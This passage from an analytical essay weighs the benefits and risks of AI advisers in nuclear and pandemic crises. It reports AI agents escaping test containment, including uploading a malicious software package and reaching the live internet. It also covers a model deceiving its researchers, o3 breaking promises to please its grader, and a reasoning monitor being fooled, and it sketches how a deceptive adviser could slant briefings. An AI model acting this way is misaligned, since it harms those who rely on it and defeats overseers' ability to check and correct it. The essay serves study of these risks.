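| Force direction | Anything from stronger communications to automated launch | From low risk to the most extreme |

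These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are fairly clear. If a maintenance model wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, a technician can inspect the pump and find the mistake, and the model's developers have many real pump failures to learn from. But if an AI adviser wrongly tells a president that an attack is under way, there may be no time to find the mistake and no way to undo the response.

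Risk also varies within a single use. Long's example starts with the binder of reference material that US presidents already have for nuclear decisions. A tablet could show the same pages. Later versions could link them to databases, then offer information that the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommend a course of action. Each change looks reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. Risk varies in a similar way in force direction. Software that reroutes an order around a damaged cable is at the safer end, while software that reassigns targets during a war because a missile has failed is near the riskier end.

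### Help for attackers

AI can also add to near-term risk by helping people who want to do harm, and cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence so far. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to break into a system. Security testers built such software to find weaknesses in their clients' defences. Combined with cheap open models, these tools search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

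The rise in attacks seems recent. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the start of November, software makers were fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate, with more than 1,000 in the Linux kernel in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks. Attackers' tools are still improving. In December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had planted no flaw for them to find.

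AI helps defenders too, but perhaps more slowly. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an NCSC official argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, while a hospital may have to cancel operations if its automated defence wrongly shuts down its network.

These attacks are a long way from a global catastrophe. The NCSC found that they exploit no new kinds of weakness, are noisy enough to detect easily, and would nearly all fail against good security practice. Old equipment in power, water and transport systems is the more serious concern, because owners often cannot update it quickly. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's assessment that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment at scale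 by 2028. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and warn that attackers could also use AI to identify nuclear weapons staff from commercial data and then deceive, harass or extort them individually.

Biological misuse is harder to assess because attacks are rare. Researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of a model's knowledge of virology and trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. A model's good score on a written test does not show that a novice could grow a virus with its help, because that also takes practical skill, equipment and materials.

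Even a small effect could be serious. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people could make and release a pandemic virus, and that each has a one in a million chance per year of trying. We would expect one attempt every 1,000 years. If AI raises the number of capable people to 10,000 without changing anyone's motives, we would expect one every 100 years. The number of capable people may hardly change, however, if laboratory skill remains the main obstacle. Controls on custom-made DNA would reduce the risk in either case.

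A ministry does little to prevent either kind of misuse by refusing AI advice, because criminals can still use open models. The danger is therefore mainly an argument against building or releasing capable models.

### Whether limits would hold

Supporters of AI in this field often reply that governments can choose the safer uses. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with bounded tasks such as maintenance, logistics, sorting satellite images, finding software flaws and some support for treaty verification. Most of the mechanisms above would then matter little, since a maintenance tool, for example, does not shorten a president's time to decide, and its false alarms would not start a war.

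Some evidence suggests that states will accept limits. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals issued by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

However, leaders give up almost nothing by keeping AI away from the launch decision, because they do not want to hand that decision over. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would accept limits that took away an advantage. The United States made a broader commitment in 2022, which Britain and France joined. It covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, and the word "informing" is what would apply to decision support. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a US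 declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former US official who also took part in the ChinaTalk interview, supports human control of the launch decision but wants AI throughout the rest of the nuclear command system.

Limits that require states to give up an advantage are harder to keep when cheating can be hidden. Suppose two states promise not to use AI to track each other's submarines. One of them values secret tracking at 10 units and would lose 30 if the other found out. It gains by cheating if the chance of discovery is below one in three, and inspectors would struggle to reach that level when the evidence is software in a guarded building. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If leaders come to believe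 that, even the limit on launch decisions may require them to give up an advantage.

Limits can also fail without anyone cheating. An intelligence agency might introduce a model to sort satellite images, then ask it to flag missile launchers, then to rank them by threat, and finally to suggest which to strike first. The Federation of American Scientists calls this function creep, and proposes that no tool should move to a more sensitive task without new testing, review and authorisation. A crisis would make that rule harder to follow, because the commander would already have a system that could do the more sensitive task.

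Some safeguards do not require trust between rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for regular independent reviews of how a state's own nuclear systems could fail, including failures that AI introduces. Each state has a reason to do this even if others refuse, since it would suffer from its own accidents. Reviewers can find a fragile model or an undisclosed use of AI, but the state would still face pressure to keep up with a faster rival.

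## The case that the risk of a harmful AI agent outweighs the benefit

Other critics expect some AI systems to pursue goals of their own, and they think this danger outweighs everything that good advice could prevent.

An AI adviser could avert a catastrophe because it can plan, understand people and access live information, but the same abilities would make it dangerous if its goals were wrong. A government can recover from most bad advice, but it may not be able to recover if a capable system works to stay out of its control.

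To help two governments back away from a war, an AI adviser has to predict how each leader would respond to a particular message, search for a sequence of offers and replies that ends well, and read intelligence reports as they arrive. A system that can do this can also predict how its own supervisors would respond if it left a fact out of a briefing.

Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that deep understanding is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen worries more about what people would do with such understanding than about systems that escape control, but the point applies to both. OpenAI reported a modest example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model trained for long-running tasks could solve hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence also gave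 it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI's tests had missed these new kinds of failure, so the company paused internal access to the model.

The argument that more useful advisers are more dangerous applies most clearly to those that devise strategies. A system that only estimates the chance of an outbreak may need little ability to plan, and some researchers hope to build capable advisers that have no goals.

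The larger the benefit of AI advice, the larger the risk of a harmful agent must be to outweigh it. In the earlier invented example, advice cut a 0.5% annual hazard by a tenth, to 0.45%. If introducing the advisers also created a one-off chance of a harmful agent causing a global catastrophe, a chance of about 5% would cancel a century of that benefit, and a chance of about 0.5% would cancel ten years of it.

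### How a power-seeking agent could arise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
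2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
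6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

An AI system that plans well may seek power even without malice, because power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose developers train an adviser to end crises without war, and score it on the results. It would score better if it had more data, if officials always followed its advice, and if nobody replaced it halfway through a crisis.

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. The AI system would respond to the people containing it, and might do so more intelligently than they could. Because other kinds of AI failure wouldn't actively resist correction in this way, he thinks people would probably notice and correct them before they reached an existential scale.

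An adviser that could prevent wars would almost by definition meet the first premise, since Carlsmith's examples of powerful tasks include persuasion and military and political strategy. If AI advice is as useful as optimists claim, the incentives described in the second premise would exist too. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether developers can tell a safe system from one that only looks safe, and whether people could stop a failure before it spread. Someone who is confident of either can reject the conclusion even if they accept the rest of the argument. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and he calls it highly unstable.

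### An adviser's route to influence

An AI adviser could cause a war without breaking into a weapons system, because leaders would already be acting on its assessments. Suppose troops are gathering at a border, and a balanced reading of the evidence gives a 30% chance of an invasion. The adviser could push a president towards mobilising by reporting 60%, by reporting 30% but leaving out that the troops have no field hospitals, or by putting mobilisation at the top of the list of options. Any of these could pass for ordinary judgement, and the president might have no independent way to check.

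A good record would earn the adviser trust, but the record is better evidence of skill than of aims. Suppose a government starts with these beliefs about a new system:

- There is a 50% chance that it is mediocre and gives good advice 70% of the time.
- There is a 45% chance that it always gives good advice because it shares the government's aims.
- There is a 5% chance that it has other aims, and will give good advice until it meets a case worth exploiting.

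After 20 good recommendations in a row, the government can be almost certain that the system isn't mediocre. The chance that the system shares the government's aims rises to about 90%. But the chance that it has other aims also doubles, to about 10%, because a system that was hiding such aims and waiting to act on them would have produced the same record.

An AI adviser that performs well also tends to be given more authority. If officials lost hours in the last crisis checking warnings that turned out to be right, they may let the adviser send the next ones directly to allies. After several years, few officials may have recent practice deciding without it. A failure would then do far more damage than in the first year.

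A harmful AI system would also face obstacles in working through people. Officials have other sources of information and interests of their own, and some will ignore a machine even if its record is good. A deceptive adviser would have to keep the same hidden aim through years of routine work, and perhaps through several software updates. No developer disclosure from 2026 shows a system doing that.

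### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside company had built hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

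In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three cases and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue.

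The search for a phone number fits Carlsmith's argument on a small scale, because the model sought money and accounts only to finish its task. But testers had asked it to carry out an attack and had removed its usual safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies, and no goal beyond the exercise. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would need an aim that lasted beyond a single task, and it would have good reason to hide that aim.

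For decision support, the biased reasoning may matter more than the hacking. A system that interprets mixed evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task could also misread a missile warning, and its explanation might mislead the people checking it. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An official who relied on an AI adviser's own account of a crisis could be misled in the same way.

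IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an incident during the training of an OpenAI agent that was learning to search a stored, offline copy of the web. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, a structured argument for why the training was safe, that the model could not do this. The company stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI decided not to restart that run, even though its reward system already penalised such escapes.

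*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes other cases from the summer. One agent found developer keys for US Department of Education data, and another took public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere. Neither appears to have exposed anything secret. These cases show that agents can exceed their instructions in ordinary search work, and the escape shows that they can find security holes their developers missed. All of this is weak evidence that agents want to escape, since a chatbot may simply have been a convenient source of answers.

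OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) says the model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on tests of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. A newer model can therefore be less trustworthy in ways that matter for oversight. But a model may deceive people to hide a shortcut or to protect a long-term plan, and only the plan would make it the kind of agent Carlsmith describes.

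### Training a model to please its grader

An experiment from July suggests one way training could produce such behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that an automated grader scores highly, teaches the model to please the grader rather than its developers. A model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that pursues good work whenever the grader rewards good work, so observing them in normal conditions does not show which is which.

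The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, instead changed what the models believed about the grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

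| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any invented documents. The 9% figure is more revealing because the model became honest when it believed that honesty would score well. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. Over the same training run, the grader also gained influence over trivial choices such as quotation mark style. There was much less change in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders.

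This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. The versions had received no safety training, and the invented documents may have changed them in unintended ways. Seeking high scores is also different from seeking power. The method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake, which might never try to take control, from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

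The model could still be a poor adviser. If officials rated its briefings and rewarded confident agreement, it would learn to agree confidently. It might also behave well only when it predicted that someone would check its work.

### Whether preventing small failures leads to a larger one

Developers respond to such findings by trying to prevent more failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that this could make the eventual outcome worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

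The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do things that they expect to make matters worse. The argument seems to apply to an AI adviser, since every year without a serious mistake is a reason to give it more authority.

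The argument can still hold without the assumption of certainty. Suppose that, without safety work, a weak system will fail and kill 100,000 people, and that with safety work, a much stronger system might fail later and kill 100 million. Safety work then reduces expected deaths only if it keeps the chance of the later failure below one in 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because causing damage doesn't require the precise control that near-perfect safety does.

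The weaker part of the argument is its focus on the first failure, because the world may suffer both disasters if developers build the stronger system anyway after the smaller one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. They agree that people should save the village, even though the next attack will then be larger. They reply that the later AI disaster may not be inevitable, and that an early one could make people try to avoid it. The case against safety work therefore depends on people learning something from a small disaster that they would not learn otherwise.

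The 2026 incidents suggest that developers can learn from events far less severe than a disaster that kills 10,000 people. After those incidents, Anthropic added new tests and OpenAI halted development twice in three months. Developers can also study failures in simulations, without waiting for a real disaster.

Safety measures do not have to lead to more power. A government can keep a reliable adviser at the same level of access for years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures help however high the climber is, such as handles on the cliff that make a fall less likely and also slow it. Limits on what an adviser can do without approval work in a similar way. Their argument is stronger when a company or a military uses each improvement in safety to justify a more powerful system, which competition makes likely.

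### Limited harm, detection and better alignment

AI agents have so far done little damage compared with any catastrophe discussed here, and this is the simplest reply to the case against AI advisers. It counts against the idea that today's systems are already pursuing large hidden plans. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because a system with little power can do only limited harm whatever its aims are, so both sides would have expected little damage at this stage.

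Developers also detect failures. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape and that staff received it three minutes later. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since resumed frontier training without live internet access, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

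Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that staff found only in August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Fortune (2026) notes that reading models' reasoning is also an imperfect check, because the reasoning does not always reflect their real goals. Slanted advice could be harder to find than a break-in, which leaves traces on a network. A bad recommendation can look like an honest mistake, and nobody may ever learn what would have happened if leaders had ignored it.

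An adviser is also harder to contain than a model in a test. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, but an adviser that needs live intelligence cannot work in isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

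A more hopeful reply is that alignment may improve with capability, because a more capable model should better understand what people want. Anthropic's tests provide some support for this. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement. But alignment got worse in GPT-6.1 Astra and the late version of o3, so capability does not seem to bring alignment by itself. Alignment probably depends more on what developers reward and how well they test the result.

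Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions usually fix problems as they arise, as they did with the ozone hole. That approach works when problems grow slowly enough for people to respond. He doubts it would work for a sudden jump in capability, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Developers could instead have to show that a system is safe before training it further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

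## The case for building advisory tools first and agents later

Some researchers share many of the hopes for AI advice and many of the fears about agents. They think the balance of risk depends on which AI systems developers build and in what order. If tools that only inform people can supply most of the good advice, people can get most of the benefit before anyone risks building a highly capable agent.

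In the earlier invented example, advice cut the annual hazard from 0.5% to 0.45%, and a one-off 5% chance of a catastrophe from a harmful agent cancelled a century of that benefit. If tools alone could cut the hazard to 0.46%, an autonomous adviser would lower it by only another 0.01 percentage points. A one-off chance of about 1% would then cancel a century of that extra benefit.

The general strategy is differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. For AI, this can mean choosing which applications to build first or choosing a safer design for the underlying system.

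### Speeding up the useful tools

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the researchers Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose bringing forward three groups of applications:

- **Knowledge:** forecasting, fact-checking, and help with hard moral and philosophical questions.
- **Coordination:** automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that can detect weapons-building without exposing everyone's private data.
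- **Specific risks:** automated research into AI safety, stronger information security, and systems that detect dangerous pathogens.

Some of these tools could overcome obstacles to using AI in diplomacy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope for negotiation tools that keep each delegation's priorities completely confidential, and for AI arms inspectors that states could trust not to leak secrets. They also warn that a small clique could use coordination tools to take and hold power, and that tools for making promises binding could also make threats binding.

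Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that deliberate effort might bring obviously profitable tools forward by weeks or months, since companies will build the most profitable ones anyway. They think the gain might be many months or even years for tools with weaker commercial incentives, but they do not expect it to be decades for any important application.

Researchers could gain some of that time by collecting records of bad decisions to train systems that help people avoid similar ones, and by writing tests that show developers whether a negotiation tool is improving. They could also improve scaffolding, the software that connects a model to other tools and calls it repeatedly. As AI does more of the research, progress on each application will depend increasingly on how much computing power companies and governments give that application. Better interfaces and preparation inside institutions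 would help people use a tool as soon as it works. This last step may matter most for decision support, because in the earlier example the benefit depended heavily on how often advice was present.

A few months can matter if they change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that in 12 months attackers will be able to use AI to disguise orders for dangerous DNA, and that a screening tool that catches the disguised orders will be ready in 14. There would be no effective defence for two months. Finishing the tool three months earlier would close that gap.

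Anyone can start building such a tool, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many competitors to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these tools.

### Whether this also speeds up dangerous AI

Work on useful applications might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this depends on the application. A negotiation tool, for example, contributes little to core AI research. It might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, but it would also slow progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The net effect is probably small.

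Automated research is different because methods that speed up one field may speed up others. Forethought proposes comparing the benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progressed more slowly without it. This comparison is sensible, but it does not show that the benefit is larger. The difficulty is greatest for automated safety research, since a system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for capabilities.

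Forethought also accepts that market forces could outweigh the effort. If a charity funds a forecasting tool that a company would have built six months later, the tool arrives at most six months sooner, and the company may respond by investing less. New models can also make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore favours applications that the market neglects. However, the market may neglect a tool because few institutions want it, and even a good advisory tool can't help prevent a catastrophe if no ministry uses it.

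### From tool AI to oracles

Forethought's proposal concerns what people use AI for. A tool that fits the proposal could still pose the danger of a harmful agent, depending on how it works internally.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. A "tool AI" would calculate which action best served a given aim, then show people the answer, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and carry out the action. If the danger came from the AI carrying out the action itself, developers could avoid it by building tools instead of agents.

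Leaving the decision to a person protects people only if that person can judge the plan. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a president may not be able to tell that the thirtieth step of a diplomatic plan gives the software more power. If the president follows the plan, it makes little difference that the software did not act by itself.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might confine and use an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. They worried that an oracle with aims of its own could pursue them through its answers. Even an oracle with the apparently harmless aim of making accurate long-term forecasts might give answers that made the world more predictable.

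Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove that incentive. Suppose a health ministry seals one forecast in every hundred at random, so that nobody reads it, and scores the system only on the sealed ones. The system cannot improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the forecasts that count. But the ministry gets no advice from the sealed forecasts, and all the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody were warned.

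The writer Gwern Branwen challenged this approach in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents save the time and cost of having a person carry out each action, and they can become more intelligent because they choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

### How Scientist AI would work

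The most developed attempt to separate advice from agency is Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and his non-profit, LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could do little except calculate probabilities.

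The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and weights each by how well it fits and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

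*P(Y given X) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory) × P(Y given X and the theory)*

Suppose doctors report an unexplained pneumonia. The system gives an 80% probability to a natural virus and 20% to an engineered one. A natural virus would have a 10% chance of reaching three more countries within a month, and an engineered virus would have a 40% chance. The system's forecast for that spread is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. A system that considered only the more likely explanation would forecast 10% and understate the risk by more than a third.

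*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for training. The first is that developers label most text as something a person said. If a general says that troops are only on exercise, the system learns that the general said so on a certain date, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. Ordinary language models learn to continue such text and may pick up the writers' aims. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the general said it.

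The other requirement, "consequence invariance", is that training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. This removes the kind of reward for pleasing a grader that seems to have shaped the late version of o3.

### What the safety argument covers

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that every system trained this way would be safe. They derive a limit on the chance of a dangerous one:

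*chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

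Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The real share could be vastly larger, because a single hidden aim could produce all the errors together.

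The argument's focus on coordinated errors also limits what it can show about crisis advice. A predictor could contribute to a nuclear war with one wrong answer, by judging a false missile alarm to be real. The theorem is about hidden goals, so it addresses the part of net risk that comes from a harmful agent but not the parts that come from unintended mistakes in advice or deliberate misuse.

The proposed guardrail has a similar problem. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much. This is cautious only if withholding the answer is safe, and during a false alarm it could leave a president with only the alarm to go on. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need separate analysis, and many such cases arise in crisis advice.

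Scientist AI is still at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what labelling text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

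### Advice that requires investigation

Gwern's point about choosing data is a serious challenge to any adviser that only answers questions, because a good adviser often needs information that nobody has collected yet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that the system suggest experiments for people to carry out. The system would favour the experiments expected to reduce uncertainty the most, which are those with the highest expected information gain.

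Suppose a virus is equally likely to be natural or engineered, which is one bit of uncertainty. A genetic test that is right 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits on average, while a survey of patients that is right 60% of the time removes about 0.03. The system can recommend the genetic test without being able to order it.

Having a person approve each step works well when the investigation is slow anyway. If laboratory work takes a day, an official's ten-minute review hardly matters. But tracing an intruder through a computer network might take 200 searches, each depending on the last. At one minute per search, the approvals alone would take more than three hours, and the intruder might have finished by then.

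Developers could let the system run certain searches on its own but not change anything. That would recover much of the speed, but it would also give the system more ways to act. OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions during ordinary search work in 2026, so developers would need to enforce read-only access technically as well as instruct the system to keep to it. Tools without this access seem adequate for planning, treaty design and many public health decisions, but weaker where the evidence changes by the minute.

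### Answers that change events

An AI system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose two rival governments both read an AI forecast of war. If the forecast is 20%, neither mobilises and the real chance is 20%. If it is 70%, both mobilise and the real chance becomes 70%. Either forecast would be accurate once released, so rewarding the system only for accuracy doesn't determine which one it gives, and whatever does determine this has a large influence on whether there is a war.

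*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This gives a single forecast, but it may not be the one a president needs to see what will happen after acting on the advice. Bengio and colleagues later proposed having the predictor estimate the effects of releasing each possible answer. Separate, auditable software would then choose between the self-fulfilling forecasts by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

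In the example, that rule would select 20%. The choice is still an action with consequences, but people can read the rule and argue about it, which they cannot do with a preference hidden in a neural network. They would also have to decide who writes the rule. A government could choose one that favoured its own position over peace, and the predictor would work equally well with that rule.

Consequence invariance may not rule out all steering by the predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe a toy world in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and each forecast slightly shifts the odds. A predictor that meets their formal symmetry condition cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the condition requires it to pull equally towards −5. But it could steer the number towards zero. They have not worked out how much protection the condition would give in realistic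 cases.

### Pressure to add autonomy

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra software. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answer, feed back the results and ask again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this route and proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to block harmful requests. That could work while a responsible organisation runs the system, but someone who stole the model could remove the check. The paper accepts that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

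The temptation to remove human approval is stronger when decisions are frequent. A company that handles 10,000 software faults a day gains a great deal by removing it, while a ministry that decides once a year whether to close an airport gains almost nothing. Gwern's economic argument is therefore weakest for the rare political decisions where good advice could prevent a catastrophe.

The ministry may not be able to choose its adviser's design independently of the market. If most customers want agents, companies will put most of their money into agents, and the most capable model available will probably be an agent. The ministry could tell that model only to give advice, but this would limit what it could do without removing any goals it had acquired in training. Forethought notes that wealthy companies often develop the dominant designs, so supporting a rival design may be very expensive.

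LawZero also intends to go beyond tools. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the non-profit 80,000 Hours in April 2026, writes that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published theorem does not cover such an agent. Building the predictor first would lead to safer agents if Bengio is right, but it could give developers a more capable component for dangerous agents if he is wrong.

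### Whether the tools arrive in time

Companies already sell AI agents, so it is too late to build advisory tools first. The remaining hope is that good tools will arrive before agents become capable of causing a catastrophe. Wiblin reports critics' concern that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. The delay would also make it less useful as a guardrail, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

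LawZero originally planned to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail that would be ready sooner, while it developed its full design. But the adapted model would have learned by imitating people, so the main safety argument for the full design would not apply to it. Forethought's tools involve the same compromise. A forecasting or negotiation tool built on a leading company's model could arrive within months, but it would inherit whatever hidden aims that model had. For now, there is little assurance that the early tools would be free of such aims, and the full design, which might provide that assurance, is not ready.

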